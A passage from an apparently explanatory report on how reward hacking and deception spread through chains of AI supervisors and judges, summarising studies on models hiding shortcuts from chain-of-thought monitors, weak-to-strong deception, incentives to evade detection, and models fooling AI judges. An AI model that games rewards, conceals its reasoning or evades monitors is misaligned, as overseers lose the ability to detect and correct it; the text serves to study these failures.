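| Successful | Student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed | Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

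In the collapsed run, the student got slightly better at maths but nearly always wrote until it reached the length limit. Training showed none of the usual signs of trouble, since the loss settled as smoothly as in the successful run. The student had also learned the teacher's preferences, becoming far more likely to write the responses the teacher scored highest than those it scored lowest.

The problem was in the preferences, and it was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained students' responses by the teachers' scores. Higher-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct in the successful run, but longer, more repetitive and almost never correct in the collapsed run.

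The teacher hardly ever wrote such text itself. One possible explanation is that once a passage has repeated several times, another repetition is the most likely continuation, even for a teacher that would not have started repeating.

The student followed the teacher's signal, but that signal had stopped tracking the quality of the solutions, so the information was not lost in the step from teacher to student. Checking how closely a student matches its supervisor would not have revealed this failure. The experiments covered only small models and mathematics.

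### When training hides the evidence

Training can also damage the reports passed back up to people. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text may mention a shortcut that the answer doesn't show. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that an AI monitor that read an agent's reasoning was much better at catching *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) than one that saw only actions and outputs.

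*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. References to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common during the run. If shortcuts increased by the same percentage, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

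In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, references to shortcuts stayed about level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Suppose a model in the export job writes, "I'll drop this column because no test covers it." If training penalises that sentence, the model can improve its score by no longer dropping such columns or by no longer mentioning that it drops them. Only the first change serves the engineer, but both avoid the penalty equally well because it applies to the text. If the model drops columns without saying so, the engineer also loses the warning that would have made a correction possible.

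Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Chains of AI supervisors use both methods. The paper describes its measures as imperfect but predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its own tests of unreleased models.

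### Good behaviour where the supervisor can check

A strong model may behave well on the cases its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for this pattern by training strong models on a weak model's labels of which replies were harmless. In some runs, they added a competing goal, such as helpfulness, which lowered the strong models' accuracy on harmlessness.

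They then checked where the new errors fell. A case counted as known to a model if, after training on correct labels, the model was at least 75% confident in the correct answer. In the tests on reward models, about 20% or more of the new errors fell on cases known to the strong model but not the weak one, and in some pairings the share was over 50%. It rose as the gap between the models widened.

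Yang and colleagues call this *weak-to-strong deception*, but the pattern doesn't require any intention to deceive. Where a weak supervisor lacks knowledge, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so they counteract a competing goal less and errors would collect there. Part of the rise came from stronger models having more knowledge that the supervisor lacked, although the share of errors grew faster than the number of such cases. The students made errors in these cases even without a competing goal, and Yang and colleagues say they can't distinguish deception from the effect of wrong labels there.

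Under either explanation, the supervisor can't recognise these errors from its own knowledge. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident didn't reduce the problem. Putting a model of intermediate strength between the weak supervisor and the model it supervised helped somewhat, probably because the intermediate model had some knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, shows why training on rewards can favour such behaviour. Suppose breaking a safety rule raises a model's expected reward by g, and a monitor that detects violations with probability q imposes a penalty c. Breaking the rule pays if

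g > q × c.

If a model gains 1 from breaking a rule and loses 10 when caught, breaking the rule raises its expected reward only if the monitor catches fewer than 10% of violations. Obedience is therefore the better policy under a monitor that catches 30%. But more training can make the model less safe if it also makes the model better at evading the monitor, because once the detection rate falls to 5%, the same reward favours breaking the rule.

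A safety rule normally gives a model information about what the principal wants. In Baum's analysis, reward can teach the model to treat the rule as an obstacle instead. The model may still explain the rule well when asked. If it can distinguish alignment training from task training, it can learn to follow the rule only during alignment training.

Baum argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often models behave this way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could be real progress, but detected cheating would also fall if models became better at hiding it, so the result depends on how the testers looked for it.

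### Mistakes that reviewers tend to miss

Companies increasingly use AI agents for alignment research, where people often can't say exactly what a correct result would look like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that, in such work, optimisation concentrates agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This could happen even if no agent attempts sabotage.

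Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes every mistake they catch.

| Round of review | Mistakes in the work | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 82% |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 18% |

The work has improved a great deal by the third round, but the reviewers now miss most of its mistakes, catching 1.6 and missing 7.4. If they assumed they were still as reliable as in the first round, they would estimate that they had missed only about 0.4. A safety assessment based on that estimate would be far too confident.

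In this example, training only removes mistakes, but real training could also add subtle ones if they help make work look convincing. The paper gives two other reasons to expect trouble. Agents' errors may not resemble the human mistakes reviewers have learned to look for, and agents may propose solutions whose supporting arguments people can't evaluate. The paper argues that such trouble is likely but doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

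### Do better judges solve the problem?

A more accurate judge gives the model fewer errors to exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that training with more accurate monitors led to less reward hacking. With idealised monitors, higher accuracy also led to better final performance, but with realistic monitors, performance was lower than that trend would predict. Models learned to get past AI judges by making a shortcut look harmless.

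Accuracy on a fixed test can be misleading in any case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose designers adjusted it until it agreed with people on 80% of a small sample. On the full set of cases, it agreed on only 51.9%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges do better if they reason before scoring. Smaller judges learned from the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models. When the smaller judges didn't reason, the models they trained showed the familiar pattern of rising scores from their own judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Models trained by reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold judge too.

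When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to deceive the gold judge as well, and that the answers often didn't do what the user had asked. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative writing test, where a model with 8 billion parameters beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. This happened even though the researchers had added a rule against such answers to the judges' instructions.

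Checking one AI judge with a stronger one is less reliable than it looks, because AI judges share many errors and a trained model can find them. Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had looked only at the gold scores.

### Fresh labels from people

A developer can also pause training at intervals, ask people to judge the model's latest answers, and retrain the reward model on their judgements. In the earlier example, where one phrase always earns a 10, people would see the phrase in many answers after one round and could mark those answers down.

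Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to provide the "gold" score. After one round, policies that had moved far enough from their starting point scored below zero. Policies that restarted from the original model each round stayed above zero even at that distance after four rounds. Gains slowed after the third round, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

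Keeping the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. A chain in which each model builds on the last may therefore be hard to repair with new labels alone.

In this experiment, the stand-in for people was never wrong, because its judgements defined what counted as right. Fresh labels from real people would still contain any mistakes those people share.

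### Limits on how far training goes

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from that model, but did not measurably improve the gold score. This suggests that the penalty works mainly as a form of early stopping.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a penalty still learned to hack their rewards, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more on other tests. The penalty may therefore have limited how far the bad behaviour spread while making it harder to see.

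Limits aimed at a known fault worked better. Cui and colleagues repeated their collapsed run but ignored every response that hit the length limit, even though this left only about 10% of responses to learn from. The student recovered, and its average accuracy over four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already trained on worked solutions avoided the collapse and raised accuracy to 16.4%. That student rarely wrote the long, repetitive responses that the teacher overrated, so training had few of them to reinforce. Both methods worked because the researchers knew what the bad responses looked like, and a subtle misreading of intent would be much harder to filter out.

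Whether a model learns to exploit a judge's weakness seems to depend heavily on how often the model stumbles on it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a model against a judge with a deliberate flaw, and the model began to exploit it after the judge had accepted about 300 flawed answers. Another model, which produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts, never exploited the flaw during the experiment. Developers could use such counts to predict which weaknesses a model will find, but only ones they already know how to recognise.
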